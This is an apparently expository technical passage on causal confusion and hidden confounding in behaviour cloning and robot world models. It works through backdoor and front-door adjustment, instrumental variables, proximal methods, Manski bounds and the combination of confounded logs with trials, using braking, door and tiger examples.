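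Both descriptions are consistent with De Haan and colleagues' graph because they concern different quantities. The dashboard light by itself is confounded with braking. Drivers usually brake when it is on, but switching it on by hand wouldn't make them brake. Once the input also shows the pedestrian, the light adds no information about what the driver will do. A cloned policy receives both as input, so Spencer and Gasse are right that it would learn the correct rule from enough demonstrations covering every combination of pedestrian and light.

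Real demonstrations contain few of the input combinations needed to tell causes from correlates. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input carries about the expert's action. The previous action carried 0.654 bits, while one of the two true causes carried only 0.377. Given the previous state and action, no input carried more than 0.03 bits, because these almost determine the current state. A standard statistical test would therefore identify none of the inputs as a cause. The causes barely vary given the past, much as the action barely varied given the state in Zhang and colleagues' linear worlds.

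An imperfect network can prefer the shortcut even with unlimited data. Suppose pedestrians are present for 50 frames, then absent for 50, and so on, and the driver brakes exactly when one is present. The light shows the previous frame's action, so it is out of date in 2% of frames. The network is too small to recognise pedestrians reliably and misjudges a random 5% of frames. When the light is off and the network detects a pedestrian, the probability that one is really there is

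0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 28%

The best prediction is still that the driver won't brake. By the same calculation, the network should predict braking whenever the light is on, even if it detects nobody. The resulting policy is right in 98% of recorded frames, but on the road it never starts to brake.

More recordings of the same driver wouldn't change this calculation, but asking the driver what to do in the frames that the cloned car reaches would. In those frames the light is always off and a pedestrian is present half the time, so only the network's own detection of the pedestrian helps to predict the driver's answer.

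Spencer and colleagues quantify how such errors accumulate. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step, the first error could come at any of T steps and cause errors at every later step, so the expected number of errors can grow as T²ε. With DAgger it grows only as Tε, if the expert can recover from a mistake. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 errors without DAgger and 0.1 with it. When the demonstrations include every state the learner will visit, a simulator can take the expert's place. Running the policy in the simulator shows which states the learner reaches, and training can then give more weight to demonstrations of those states.

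A truly hidden confounder causes a different problem. In the earlier braking example, the driver brakes in 18% of moments with the same history. A perfect clone also brakes 18% of the time, but without regard to the unseen pedestrian. Its collision rate is

0.1 × (0.18 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.8) ≈ 6.7%

compared with 1.7% for the driver. More recordings would only confirm the 18%. So would asking the driver what to do at such moments, because the answers would again depend on a pedestrian the policy can't see.

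The diagnoses therefore make different predictions:

| Situation | More demonstrations | Asking the expert in states the learner reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The learner has the expert's information and can represent the expert's rule | Solve the problem if they cover the relevant combinations | Solves the problem |
| The learner has the information but can't represent the rule | Leave errors that can compound | Limits compounding |
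| The expert used hidden information | Leave the policy worse than the expert | Can't supply the missing information |

The evidence from the standard tests favours covariate shift. In some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, more demonstrations closed the gap. Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments in which earlier papers, including de Haan and colleagues', had found that cloning performed poorly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. They also found that cloning 25 demonstrations nearly always came close to the expert's score in seven common control tasks, for example 3,258 against 3,554 in Hopper. They stress that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors seen in real robots, so the results don't rule out hidden confounding in recordings of human drivers.

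### Why the demonstrator acted, and what the action did

A cloned policy, which learns p(a | h), can be wrong about why the demonstrator acted even when a world model, which learns p(y | h, a), is right about what the action did. The world model can also be wrong when the policy is right.

A world model trained on the dashboard recordings could correctly learn that braking slows the car and turns on the light. It can do this without information about why the driver braked, because the picture contains everything the driver responded to. If the driver always brakes for pedestrians, though, the recordings don't show what happens when a driver doesn't. When a pedestrian is out of the camera's view, the clone's 18% accurately describes the driver, but the world model wrongly predicts that braking makes a pedestrian more likely to appear.

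Remedies for causal confusion therefore don't necessarily help a world model, and some could harm it. Leaving out the car's past path improved Wang and colleagues' driving policy, but doing the same in a world model could make the car's speed a hidden confounder. Gaze and markers indicate which visible objects mattered to a person, but not what an object outside the picture was doing. Frequent glances outside the camera's view would at least suggest that the operator was responding to something the video doesn't show.

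The copycat experiments do bear on world models, because actions that are easy to predict from earlier ones vary little once the history is fixed. Wen and colleagues' prediction error for the expert is an upper bound on this variation. In Hopper, the average variance of the action given a history that includes the last nine actions is at most 0.0086, or a standard deviation of about 0.09. Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that when the variation is this small, a predictor can fit the logs well and still be badly wrong about other actions. If it ignores its action input and predicts the result of the demonstrator's usual behaviour, its error will be largest when the planner evaluates a switch, such as from braking to accelerating.

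### World-action models

World-action models, a newer type of robot policy, first predict a future, such as a short video, and then decode an action that matches it. Yu proves that a world-action model trained only to imitate demonstrations ideally learns the same policy as behaviour cloning. Its ability to predict a future therefore doesn't show that it can predict the effects of its actions.

Let q_F(y | h) be the predicted distribution over futures, and q_I(a | h, y) the distribution over actions decoded from a future. The policy is

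π(a | h) = Σ_y q_F(y | h) · q_I(a | h, y)

With perfect training, the two factors are p(y | h) and p(a | h, y). Summing their product over y gives p(a | h), the same distribution that behaviour cloning learns. Yu's Theorem 4.6 assumes that both methods use the same recordings and history, that the networks can represent the true distributions, and that training finds the optimum. The world-action model must also sample futures in proportion to their predicted probabilities.

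In the example of the hidden pedestrian, let the future y be whether someone steps out. The model generates a pedestrian in 10% of futures. It decodes braking from 90% of those and from 10% of the others, so it brakes 18% of the time, as the clone does. The generated pedestrian appears independently of any real one, so the collision rate is again 6.7%. The theorem doesn't cover a model that always chooses the most likely future. Here that future has no pedestrian, so such a model would brake only 10% of the time.

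Trained systems can still differ considerably in practice. Predicting the future lets a model learn from large video collections, and an action is easier to infer when the training data show what happened next. Small differences can also accumulate. If two policies differ by up to 3% at each step, Yu's upper bound on the difference in their behaviour over 50 steps is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The same model can also compare actions, if engineers use Bayes' rule to turn its two predictions around:

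p(y | h, a) = q_F(y | h) · q_I(a | h, y) / π(a | h)

For braking and a pedestrian, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.18 = 0.5, the same confounded figure an ordinary world model learns from these logs. Yu shows that the result is interventional only under the usual conditions of consistency, exchangeability and positivity.

Unlike imitation, which by design can at best match the demonstrator, planning can beat the demonstrator when the model's predictions are interventional. In the braking example, a planner that considers only collisions would lower the collision rate from the driver's 1.7% to 1% if it used the correct probabilities. With confounded probabilities, it would raise the rate to 8%, which is worse than the clone's 6.7%.

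World-action models can also suffer from causal confusion. To predict video, they must represent the whole scene, including a tablecloth or clutter that did not influence the demonstrator. *CausalWAM* (October 2026) studies how to keep such details out of the action decoder. Its theory assumes that the image determines the full state s and that the action is a = π(s, η), where η is independent noise. Among the models that fit the recordings, the method searches for one whose actions depend on as few state variables as possible. Under further conditions, the selected variables contain all the information in the true causes and nothing else, even when the causes are correlated with the clutter.

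One of those conditions requires the way an action depends on its causes to vary enough between states. The paper points out that this condition fails if the action depends only on the sum of two variables. It also fails for a common reaching movement in which the operator always closes half the gap between the hand and the cup. If the state lists the two positions separately, the action depends only on their difference, so a model could replace the two causes with a single variable, the gap.

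In a simulation where four of 20 state variables drove the actions, the method recovered those four almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For robots, the researchers added an attention module to Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's world-action model. The module selects which pieces of the image and the instruction to pass to the action decoder, and a penalty discourages it from spreading its attention over more than 32 pieces.

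Average success on 17 simulated kitchen tasks rose from 24% to 43%. Success rose on 13 tasks and fell on four, including closing a toaster oven (51% to 37%). On the four tasks with the highest success, the researchers also restricted what the action decoder could see. Success was 71% with the full image, 60% with only the selected pieces, and 25% with the same number of random pieces. The selected pieces therefore contain most of what the policy needs for those tasks.

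It is less clear that the sparsity penalty caused the improvement, because the comparison model lacked the entire module. The robot system keeps its original connection from the full image to the action decoder, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. The theory also doesn't cover the braking example, where the image doesn't reveal the full state.

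## Assumptions that recover action effects from logs

In the braking example, a hidden reason influenced the demonstrator. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* points out that in such cases, logs generally determine an action's effect only with extra assumptions or information. Statisticians have found several ways to use such information, but most need a variable that ordinary robot logs lack, and each assumes something about how that variable relates to the others.

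### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

Suppose a wide-angle camera on the car's roof records whether a pedestrian is waiting. Call this variable z. If the history and z together account for every link between the driver's reasons and the outcome, backdoor adjustment gives the effect of an action. The formula is the one that Rezende and colleagues applied to an agent's intended action:

p(y | h, do(a)) = Σ_z p(z | h) · p(y | h, a, z)

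da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the same formula for rewards. It weights the result for each value of z by p(z | h) instead of the confounded p(z | h, a).

In the braking example, the roof camera shows a pedestrian in 10% of moments. In those moments the logged collision rate is 0.1 with braking and 0.8 without, and it is zero when nobody is there. Adjustment therefore gives

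- braking: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01
- not braking: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.08

These are the correct rates, where the unadjusted logs gave 0.05 and 0.01.

Only the training recordings need to contain z. At planning time, the model can draw z from p(z | h) and predict the outcome from h, a and z, so the car needs the roof camera only during data collection.

The adjustment variable z must not be an effect of the action. Adjusting for the car's speed one second later would compare braking and non-braking cars that ended up at the same speed, which would remove most of braking's effect from the comparison. Positivity must also hold for each value of z. As in Yu's coin example, it fails if z fully determines the action.

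A slightly inaccurate recording of the confounder can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose a sensor replaces the roof camera and gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not a pedestrian is there. It raises an alarm in 18% of moments. After braking, the collision rate is 9% with an alarm and 1% without. When the driver doesn't brake, the rates are 8% and about 0.1%. Adjusting for the alarm gives

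- braking: 0.18 × 0.09 + 0.82 × 0.01 ≈ 2.4%
- not braking: 0.18 × 0.08 + 0.82 × 0.001 ≈ 1.5%

Braking still looks more dangerous because the driver usually sees pedestrians that the sensor misses, so braking without an alarm remains evidence that someone is there.

### Adjusting along a sequence of actions

Plans with several actions need more care, because the reason for a later action can be an effect of an earlier one. Suppose an operator lifts a mug, which slips 30% of the time after a fast lift and 10% of the time after a slow one. The operator tightens the grip 90% of the time when the mug slips and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A slipping mug falls 20% of the time if the operator tightens the grip and 80% of the time otherwise. A mug that doesn't slip never falls.

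If a planner lifts fast and leaves the grip unchanged, the mug falls with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. In the logs, these actions mostly occur together when nothing slipped. Slips occur in only 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63) ≈ 4.5% of such episodes, so the mug falls in about 3.6% of them.

Ignoring the slip leaves this bias. Holding the slip fixed would be wrong too, because it would remove the harm that lifting fast does. With s for the slip, the correct calculation first predicts s from the lift and then uses it to predict the fall:

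p(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_s p(s | a₁) · p(y | s, a₁, a₂)

Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, states the general condition, the sequential backdoor criterion. The variables recorded at each step must not be effects of the current or later actions. Together with everything recorded earlier, they must also block every non-causal link between the current action and the outcome.

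A world model that predicts one frame at a time already performs this calculation if the frames show the slip. If only a touch sensor in the gripper detects the slip, the model must predict both the next frame and the sensor's reading at every step. A single reading from the start of the episode would not be enough.

### Instruments

Researchers can use an instrument to recover an action's effect without measuring the confounder. An instrument is a recorded variable that is independent of the hidden confounder, changes the action, and affects the outcome only through the action (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025, *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*).

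In the box-pushing example, the push was a = κu + σζ, where u is the hidden weight and ζ is everything else that varies the push. Suppose the remote-control software adds a small random force to each command and stores it, so that ζ appears in the log. Because ζ is unrelated to the weight,

Cov(a, ζ) = σ and Cov(y, ζ) = βσ, so Cov(y, ζ) / Cov(a, ζ) = β

With the earlier numbers this is 0.5/0.5 = 1, the correct effect, where ordinary regression gave −0.6.

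The estimate is less precise because the box's weight still affects the distance and now acts as noise. With n pushes, the standard error is at least 2/(σ√n), which is 0.04 for 10,000 pushes at σ = 0.5 and 0.4 for the same number of pushes at σ = 0.05.

A weak instrument also magnifies the bias from any violation of the conditions. If the random force shakes the table and adds 0.1ζ directly to the distance, the estimate becomes 1 + 0.1/σ, which is 1.2 at σ = 0.5 and 3 at σ = 0.05. Ordinary logs rarely contain an instrument. An unsteady hand varies the push, for example, but the log records only the total push and not the part due to unsteadiness.

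The simple ratio also assumes that the hidden variable does not alter the action's effect. Suppose a randomly timed chime reminds the driver to brake. It raises braking from 10% to 50% when no pedestrian is waiting, but leaves it at 90% when one is. The chime meets all three conditions, but it doesn't change the collision rate because it changes braking only when no pedestrian is there. The ratio is therefore zero, and braking appears to have no effect. Even where the assumption holds, the ratio gives only an average effect, while a video model needs the whole distribution of futures.

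Recent work in robot learning has mostly used instruments for imitation. Shao and colleagues separate two kinds of hidden variable. Some are visible to the expert, such as seasonal demand when an airline sets ticket prices. Others are noise that the expert can't see either, such as fluctuating operating costs that shift the final price. The noise affects both states and recorded actions, so a cloned policy can mistake its traces for reasons. The method assumes that the noise adds to the expert's intended action, and that the noise now is independent of the noise k steps ago. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as an instrument. The learned policy π must satisfy

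E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The DML-IL algorithm first trains a model that continues a trajectory from the older history. It then trains the policy to predict the expert's action from these generated continuations, which the actual noise of the last k steps did not influence.

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated walking or hopping robots, with 40 trajectories of 500 steps. It beat the other methods on all four tasks. In ticket pricing, plain behaviour cloning did little better than a random policy. DML-IL's advantage shrank as k rose from 1 to 20, because a history that ends 20 steps ago gives little information about the present.

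Choosing k is a weak point, which *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) addresses. An earlier method assumed that each confounder affects only two successive actions, and it performed worse when the paper's experiments let confounders affect three. The paper's method, C2L, tests past states one by one as candidate instruments. For each candidate, it fits a rule that predicts the action from the current state, chosen so that the remaining error averages zero whatever the candidate's value. It accepts the candidate if the error is also statistically independent of the candidate. With enough trajectories, C2L picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in three simulated environments, and about 90% of the time in two of them.

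The resulting policies beat the alternatives, but they also did so in a version of the tests without confounders, so removing confounding can't fully explain their lead.

Both methods estimate how the demonstrator responds to a state, which a world model doesn't need. A past state isn't a valid instrument for the action's effect, because it also influences the next frame through the current state. Holding the current state fixed doesn't help, because any remaining link between the past state and the action may run through the hidden variables. In the braking example, DML-IL would at best recover the overall 18% braking rate.

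### Two noisy measurements

Adjusting for the 90% accurate sensor, W, was not enough. A second sensor, Z, can make up for W's errors, even if we don't know how accurate either one is. In this example, Z is right 80% of the time. For this to work, the two sensors' errors must be independent once we know whether a pedestrian is there, neither sensor may affect collisions, and braking must not affect W's reading.

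| Moments in the logs | How often W raises an alarm | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, Z raises an alarm | 74% | 8% |
| Braking, Z is silent | 26% | 2% |
| Not braking, Z raises an alarm | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Not braking, Z is silent | 10.2% | 0.2% |

For a fixed action, W's alarm rate and the collision rate both rise linearly with the probability that a pedestrian is there, so the two braking rows are points on one line relating collision rate to alarm rate. W raises an alarm in 18% of all moments, so the line's height at 18% is the collision rate for imposed braking. The collision rate rises by 6 percentage points when the alarm rate rises by 48, so moving from an alarm rate of 26% down to 18% lowers the collision rate from 2% to 1%. The line for not braking has a slope of 1, and extending it from an alarm rate of 13.8% to 18% gives a collision rate of 8%, which is correct, as is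 the 1% for braking.

In matrix form this is

P(y | do(a)) = P(y | a, Z) · P(W | a, Z)⁻¹ · P(W)

where P(y | a, Z) holds the two collision rates, and P(W | a, Z) is a 2 × 2 table of how often each reading of W accompanies each reading of Z. The table has an inverse only if W's alarm rate differs between the two readings of Z. If it doesn't, the two points coincide and there is no line to extend. With more hidden states the table must be larger, and its rank must equal their number.

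When the points lie close together, a small error produces a larger one in the estimate. If the 3.8% were one percentage point too high, the estimate for not braking would rise from 8% to 10.2%. Errors shared by W and Z distort the estimates more. In the extreme case where W repeats Z, the method reduces to adjustment for one inaccurate sensor and gives 3.6% for braking and 1.2% for not braking.

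Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, extended the single-decision version of this method to sequences. They use the previous and current observations as the two measurements, because both are noisy views of the current hidden state. To predict the rewards of a new policy, they multiply one such inverse matrix per step. When states and observations are binary, the method works if the probability of the current observation depends on the previous one after every action.

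The condition fails if the hidden state changes at random at every step, as the swamp cells do in Huang and colleagues' maze. It also fails in the braking example, where the frames show no sign of the pedestrian until it is too late. The extra measurements have to come from sensors outside the model's input.

The number of possible observations is a further obstacle. *A Spectral Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation for POMDPs* (2021) describes the original result as applying when there are as many hidden states as observations, but a camera can produce an enormous number of different frames. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore also analyse a version that separates visible from hidden variables, so that the matrices need only be as large as the number of hidden states.

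The researchers tested that version on simulated medical decisions, where a doctor's mood and impression of the patient were hidden but left noisy traces, as written notes might. They used three environments, each with ten million trajectories of four steps. In the typical environment, their estimates stayed accurate as the confounding grew stronger, while a standard method that reweights the logged rewards became more biased and eventually ranked the worse policy higher. They found the other two environments by searching for less favourable cases. In one, their estimates became unstable because the matrices were nearly impossible to invert. In the other, the standard method was unbiased despite the confounding. The use of ten million trajectories for four binary hidden and visible features suggests how demanding the approach would be for video.

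Later methods, called proximal methods, replace the inverse matrix with a learned bridge function. For braking, the bridge assigns 0.1125 to an alarm from W and −0.0125 to silence. Averaging these values over the moments in either braking row gives that row's collision rate, and averaging over all moments gives 0.18 × 0.1125 − 0.82 × 0.0125 = 0.01. One value is negative, so the bridge is not a probability. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the method's assumptions depend on which measurements are chosen, and that every action must have some chance of occurring in every hidden state.

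Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2026) come closest to learning a world model in *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They learn one bridge for rewards and another for transitions between observations. The dataset must include an extra measurement taken before the first action, such as a calibration reading. They also assume that a bridge exists, and that the history and the extra measurement are informative enough to distinguish any two functions of hidden state and action.

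Correcting only the rewards would not fix a video model. The earlier *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies to correct the rewards but keeps a transition model that averages over the expert's behaviour. That model is the observational conditional, so its predicted futures remain confounded even if the rewards are right.

### The front-door route

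Sometimes the log contains a step between the action and the outcome. A command moves the robot's hand, and the hand's movement m moves the cup. If the command affects the cup only through m, and the hidden variable does not influence m except through the command, front-door adjustment applies:

p(y | h, do(a)) = Σₘ p(m | h, a) · Σ_a′ p(a′ | h) · p(y | h, a′, m)

The inner sum computes the effect of a movement, using the logged command a′ to adjust for the operator's hidden reasons. The outer sum averages over the movements that command a produces. The dataset must include both commands and measured movements, and each movement must sometimes occur under each command.

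The assumption fails when the hand makes contact with an object. If the hand stalls against a heavy box, for example, the box's hidden weight affects the hand's movement. The approach is more plausible for motion through free space, but robots need it less there.

### Recording what every agent did

In scenes with several agents, the hidden reason for an action is often a shared plan. Ghosh studies a corridor too narrow for two agents to pass, with a recess where one can wait. Suppose agent 2 withdraws into the recess half the time, and agent 1 advances in 90% of those cases and 10% of the others. In the logs, the corridor is blocked in only 10% of the cases where agent 1 advances. If a planner made agent 1 advance regardless of what agent 2 does, the corridor would be blocked 50% of the time.

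Ghosh's theorem recovers the 50% by averaging over the other agents' recorded actions, a⁻:

p(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σ_a⁻ p(s′ | h, a, a⁻) · p(a⁻ | h)

This is backdoor adjustment with the other agents' actions in place of z. It assumes that the hidden plan affects the next state s′ only through the recorded actions. The braking example violates this assumption because the pedestrian affects the collision directly. The example would satisfy it if the dataset treated the pedestrian as another agent and recorded every step they took.

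The logged actions must also vary. In three simulated coordination tasks, Ghosh replaced between 1% and 99% of the demonstrators' actions with random ones and trained world models on the resulting data. The models then predicted outcomes under an adversarial policy unlike anything in that data. More randomness consistently lowered the prediction error, by up to a factor of 100 in the navigation task.

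The models receive every agent's actions, so with full observation the theorem's assumption leaves no confounding in their predictions. The gain therefore most likely comes from better coverage of states and actions. Consistent with this, a model without a graph did just as well on the same data as Ghosh's models, which use an estimated causal graph to weight their inputs. Across 1,240 trained models, better graphs were correlated with better predictions, but the correlation disappeared among models trained with the same amount of randomness. The graph did help in some cases with partial observation.

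Random actions did not prepare the models for rearranged rooms. The median ratio of a model's error in a rearranged room to its error in its training layout rose from 1.9 at 1% randomness to 5.3 at 99%. Part of that rise may come from a smaller error in the training layout. When Ghosh kept the layout and changed only the transition rule, the ratio stayed near 1.

### Letting a network infer the confounder

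If no sensor records the hidden variable, a network could try to infer it from the video. *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) does this for physical properties that stay fixed within a scene, such as mass and friction. Recurrent networks estimate these properties from the frames, and the model uses the estimates to predict what would happen if someone moved or removed an object. The intervention is on the state, and the agent's actions are averaged out in the mathematics.

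By their theorem, the interventional distributions are identifiable if the estimate converges to the true confounder. The theorem assumes this convergence, which is the hardest part of the problem. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (2020) similarly uses a model of the confounder without studying how to fit one.

Fitting the logs does not guarantee convergence to the truth. In the braking example, a model with a binary hidden variable has seven unknowns: how common the variable is, two braking rates and four collision rates. At a given history, the logs give three numbers: a braking rate of 18%, a collision rate of 5% after braking, and a collision rate of about 1% otherwise. All the models below reproduce these numbers. In the first two, collisions happen only when the hidden variable is present.

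| | True model | Wrong hidden variable | No hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable present | 10% | 20% | – |
| Driver brakes if present | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| Driver brakes if absent | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Collision if present, braking | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Collision if present, not braking | 80% | 8% | 1% |
| **Collision if someone imposes braking** | 1% | 1.8% | 5% |
| **Collision if someone imposes not braking** | 8% | 1.6% | 1% |

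More data of the same kind can't separate them. Training may even favour the last column, because the training loss of a variational autoencoder, a common type of latent-variable model, includes a penalty for storing information in the hidden variable. A model that leaves the variable unused avoids this penalty and still fits these logs perfectly.

Inference is more likely to succeed when the hidden variable persists and leaves repeated traces. For example, several collisions can reveal a ball's mass. But if the history reveals the mass completely, an ordinary model given the same history has no confounder left to infer. Noisy traces are useful for the same reason as the two pedestrian sensors, and must meet similar conditions.

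### What the logs can check

Each approach to recovering action effects relies on assumptions that can be only partly tested with the logs. The rest must be justified from knowledge of how the recordings were made.

| Route | Testable with logs | Requires outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Each action occurs at each value of the recorded variable | The variable covers all the demonstrator's hidden reasons |
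| Instrument | It changes the action | It is independent of the confounder and acts only through the action |
| Two measurements | One varies with the other for each action | Their errors are independent |
| Front-door | Each movement occurs under each command | The command acts only through the movement |
| All agents' actions | The actions vary enough | The shared plan acts only through them |
| Inferred confounder | The model fits the logs | The inferred variable is the real confounder |

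Data can reveal some violations of the assumptions in the right-hand column. Braking can't change whether the sensor W detects a pedestrian, yet W raises an alarm in 50% of braking moments and 11% of the others. This difference exposes the hidden confounder. It should vanish after we adjust for a variable that covers the driver's reasons for braking. If it remains, the variable is incomplete, but even if it vanishes, the driver may have had other reasons that W doesn't respond to.

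At least one of the assumptions behind using two measurements is wrong if they lead to an impossible estimate, such as a negative collision rate, that sampling error can't explain. The same is true if the table of the two measurements has a higher rank than the assumed number of hidden states allows.

Zeng and colleagues prove that their test for valid instruments accepts every past state, valid or not, if all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian. The fitting step makes the error uncorrelated with the candidate instrument, and jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. The test can only work if some of the noise is non-Gaussian or the relationships are suitably nonlinear. Shao and colleagues likewise say that k generally can't be verified from data, although independence tests offer indirect evidence.

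Engineers who record more than one extra variable can estimate an action's effect with different methods and compare the results. In the box example, adjusting for a measured weight and using the stored random force should both give an effect of 1. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error, at least one assumption is false. Agreement is more persuasive when the methods would fail for different reasons. A faulty scale would distort the first estimate and a shaking table would distort the second, and the two errors would be unlikely to match.

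## Bounds from confounded logs, and adding a few trials

Even when engineers can't justify any of these assumptions, confounded logs still rule out some answers. Let Y(a) again be the outcome that would follow if someone imposed action a. At any history, the demonstrator either took a or did something else, so

p(y | h, do(a)) = P(Y(a) = y, A = a | h) + P(Y(a) = y, A ≠ a | h)

By consistency, the part with A = a is p(y, a | h), the share of logged moments in which the demonstrator took a and y followed. In the remaining moments nobody saw what a would have led to. It might always have led to y, or never, so that part lies between 0 and 1 − p(a | h). This gives

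p(y, a | h) ≤ p(y | h, do(a)) ≤ p(y, a | h) + 1 − p(a | h)

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind around 1990. They require consistency but not exchangeability or positivity. Their width equals the share of moments in which the demonstrator took a different action.

Gasse and colleagues apply the bounds to their door example, in which button A opens the door when the light is red and button B opens it when the light is green. The light is red 60% of the time. Suppose someone who sees the light presses A 90% of the time when it is red and 40% of the time when it is green, and the logs omit the colour.

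| | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of presses | 70% | 30% |
| Share of all moments with this press and an open door | 54% | 24% |
| Door opens, among logged presses | 77% | 80% |
| Bounds if someone imposes the press | 54–84% | 24–94% |
| True rate if someone imposes the press | 60% | 40% |

The logged rates favour the wrong button. The bounds contain both true rates, but they overlap, so they don't show which button is better.

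In the braking example, the driver brakes in 18% of moments. Braking followed by a collision makes up 0.9% of all moments, and not braking followed by a collision makes up 0.8%. The collision rate therefore lies between 0.9% and 82.9% if someone imposes braking, and between 0.8% and 18.8% if someone imposes not braking. These ranges overlap, so we again can't rank the actions from the logs. The true rates are 1% for braking and 8% for not braking.

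In fact, these bounds can never rank two actions when all the data come from one demonstrator. To show that a leads to y more often than b does, the lower bound for a would have to exceed the upper bound for b:

p(y, a | h) > p(y, b | h) + 1 − p(b | h), or equivalently p(y, a | h) + p(not y, b | h) > 1

The two probabilities in the last inequality cover moments with different actions, so their sum can't exceed 1. We can still use the bounds to compare an action with a fixed standard. For example, they show that never braking would cause a collision in at most 18.8% of these moments.

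Logs from demonstrators with different habits can make it possible to rank actions. Suppose a cautious driver brakes for every pedestrian and in 95% of other moments, while a careless one brakes for 10% of pedestrians and in 2% of other moments. The cautious driver's logs put the collision rate for imposed braking between 0.010 and 0.055. The careless driver's logs put the rate for not braking between 0.072 and 0.100. If both drivers meet hidden pedestrians equally often, braking must be safer, even though both drivers react to something the camera doesn't show. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses several datasets in a similar way, computing an upper bound on the value of each state from each dataset and keeping the smallest.

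### Longer plans

Theorem 1 of Gasse and colleagues extends the bounds to a sequence of T actions and the observations that follow them. Write

L = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) and P = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | hₜ)

If someone imposes the whole sequence, the probability of those observations lies between L and L + 1 − P. The gap between the bounds now covers every case in which the demonstrator departed from the plan at any step.

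If the demonstrator takes each planned action with probability 0.7, the width of the bounds is 0.3 after one step, 0.66 after three, and 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 after ten. Ten steps are only 2.5 seconds of robot movement in V-JEPA 2-AC. To keep the width below 0.1 over ten steps, the demonstrator would have to take each planned action about 99% of the time. Long plans therefore have tight bounds only if they closely follow what the demonstrator does.

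With continuous actions, the bounds run from 0 to 1 even for one step, because any exact movement has probability zero. Engineers can group similar movements and treat each group as one action, but the movements in a group should have nearly the same effect. That may be true of a few extra degrees of tilt when a mug is empty, but not when it is full.

### Fitting logs and trials together

In a trial, whoever chooses the action uses nothing beyond the model's history, so the results aren't confounded. With enough trials, engineers wouldn't need the logs at all. Gasse and colleagues ask whether confounded logs can reduce the number of trials needed. Their method has three steps:

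1. Mark each recording with its source: i = 0 for logs and i = 1 for trials.
2. Fit one model with a hidden state z to all the recordings. Both sources share the same starting distribution for z, the same effects of actions on z, and the same link from z to the observations. Only the rule for choosing actions differs. In the logs it may depend on z, and in the trials it may depend only on the history.
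3. Predict as if for a trial, without treating the candidate action as evidence about z:

q(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, i = 1) = Σ_z q(z | hₜ, i = 1) Σ_z′ q(z′ | z, aₜ) · q(oₜ₊₁ | z′)

Trials can distinguish between the previous section's three models, which fit the braking logs equally well. Fifty trials without braking would produce an average of four collisions under the correct model and fewer than one under either of the others.

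Gasse and colleagues prove that the joint fit recovers the interventional distribution if the model has at least as many hidden states as the world and there are enough logs and trials. With unlimited logs, the model's predictions also satisfy the bounds of Theorem 1, however few trials there are. Any model with this structure that matches the logs must satisfy those bounds, so the method never has to compute them.

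In the door example, suppose someone tries each button ten times and the door opens five times for each. The trials alone give no reason to prefer either button. But the logs show that A works at least 54% of the time, so the estimate for A rises from 50% to 54%, and A becomes the better choice. The estimate for B stays at 50% because that is within the bounds from the logs, 24% to 94%.

### The door and tiger experiments

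Gasse and colleagues compared their method with using only the trials and with naive pooling, which treats the logs as if they were trials. They measured how far each learned model was from the true interventional distribution and how much reward a planner earned using that model.

The door experiment used 512 logged presses and up to 512 trials. The second experiment used a standard puzzle with two doors, one hiding a tiger (a reward of −100) and the other a treasure (+10). For a reward of −1, the agent can listen for a roar, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Each episode lasts 50 steps, and the experiment combined 512 logged episodes with up to 8,192 trial episodes.

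In the main version of both experiments, the demonstrator knew the hidden state and usually, but not always, chose well. Averaged over ten runs, the joint model approached the truth with fewer trials than either alternative. In the door experiment, naive pooling helped when there were few trials, but its bias then took many trials to overcome.

The appendix reports results with different demonstrators. In the tiger problem, one demonstrator never opened the wrong door, so the logs contained no −100 rewards. With naive pooling, the agent became too willing to open doors and often opened the tiger's door. The joint model made the same mistake with up to four trial episodes, but corrected it quickly with more.

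Gasse and colleagues say that their method matches or beats the alternatives in every case, but the appendix shows some exceptions. When the demonstrator acted at random, there was no confounding to correct. Naive pooling learned fastest on the tiger problem in this case, while the joint model had to learn that the hidden state didn't affect the demonstrator's choices. When the door demonstrator succeeded only with button A, naive pooling exaggerated A's advantage, which gave a less accurate model but a very good policy, because A is the better button. When the tiger demonstrator never found the treasure, naive pooling produced a policy too cautious to open doors, which initially earned more reward than the joint model's riskier choices.

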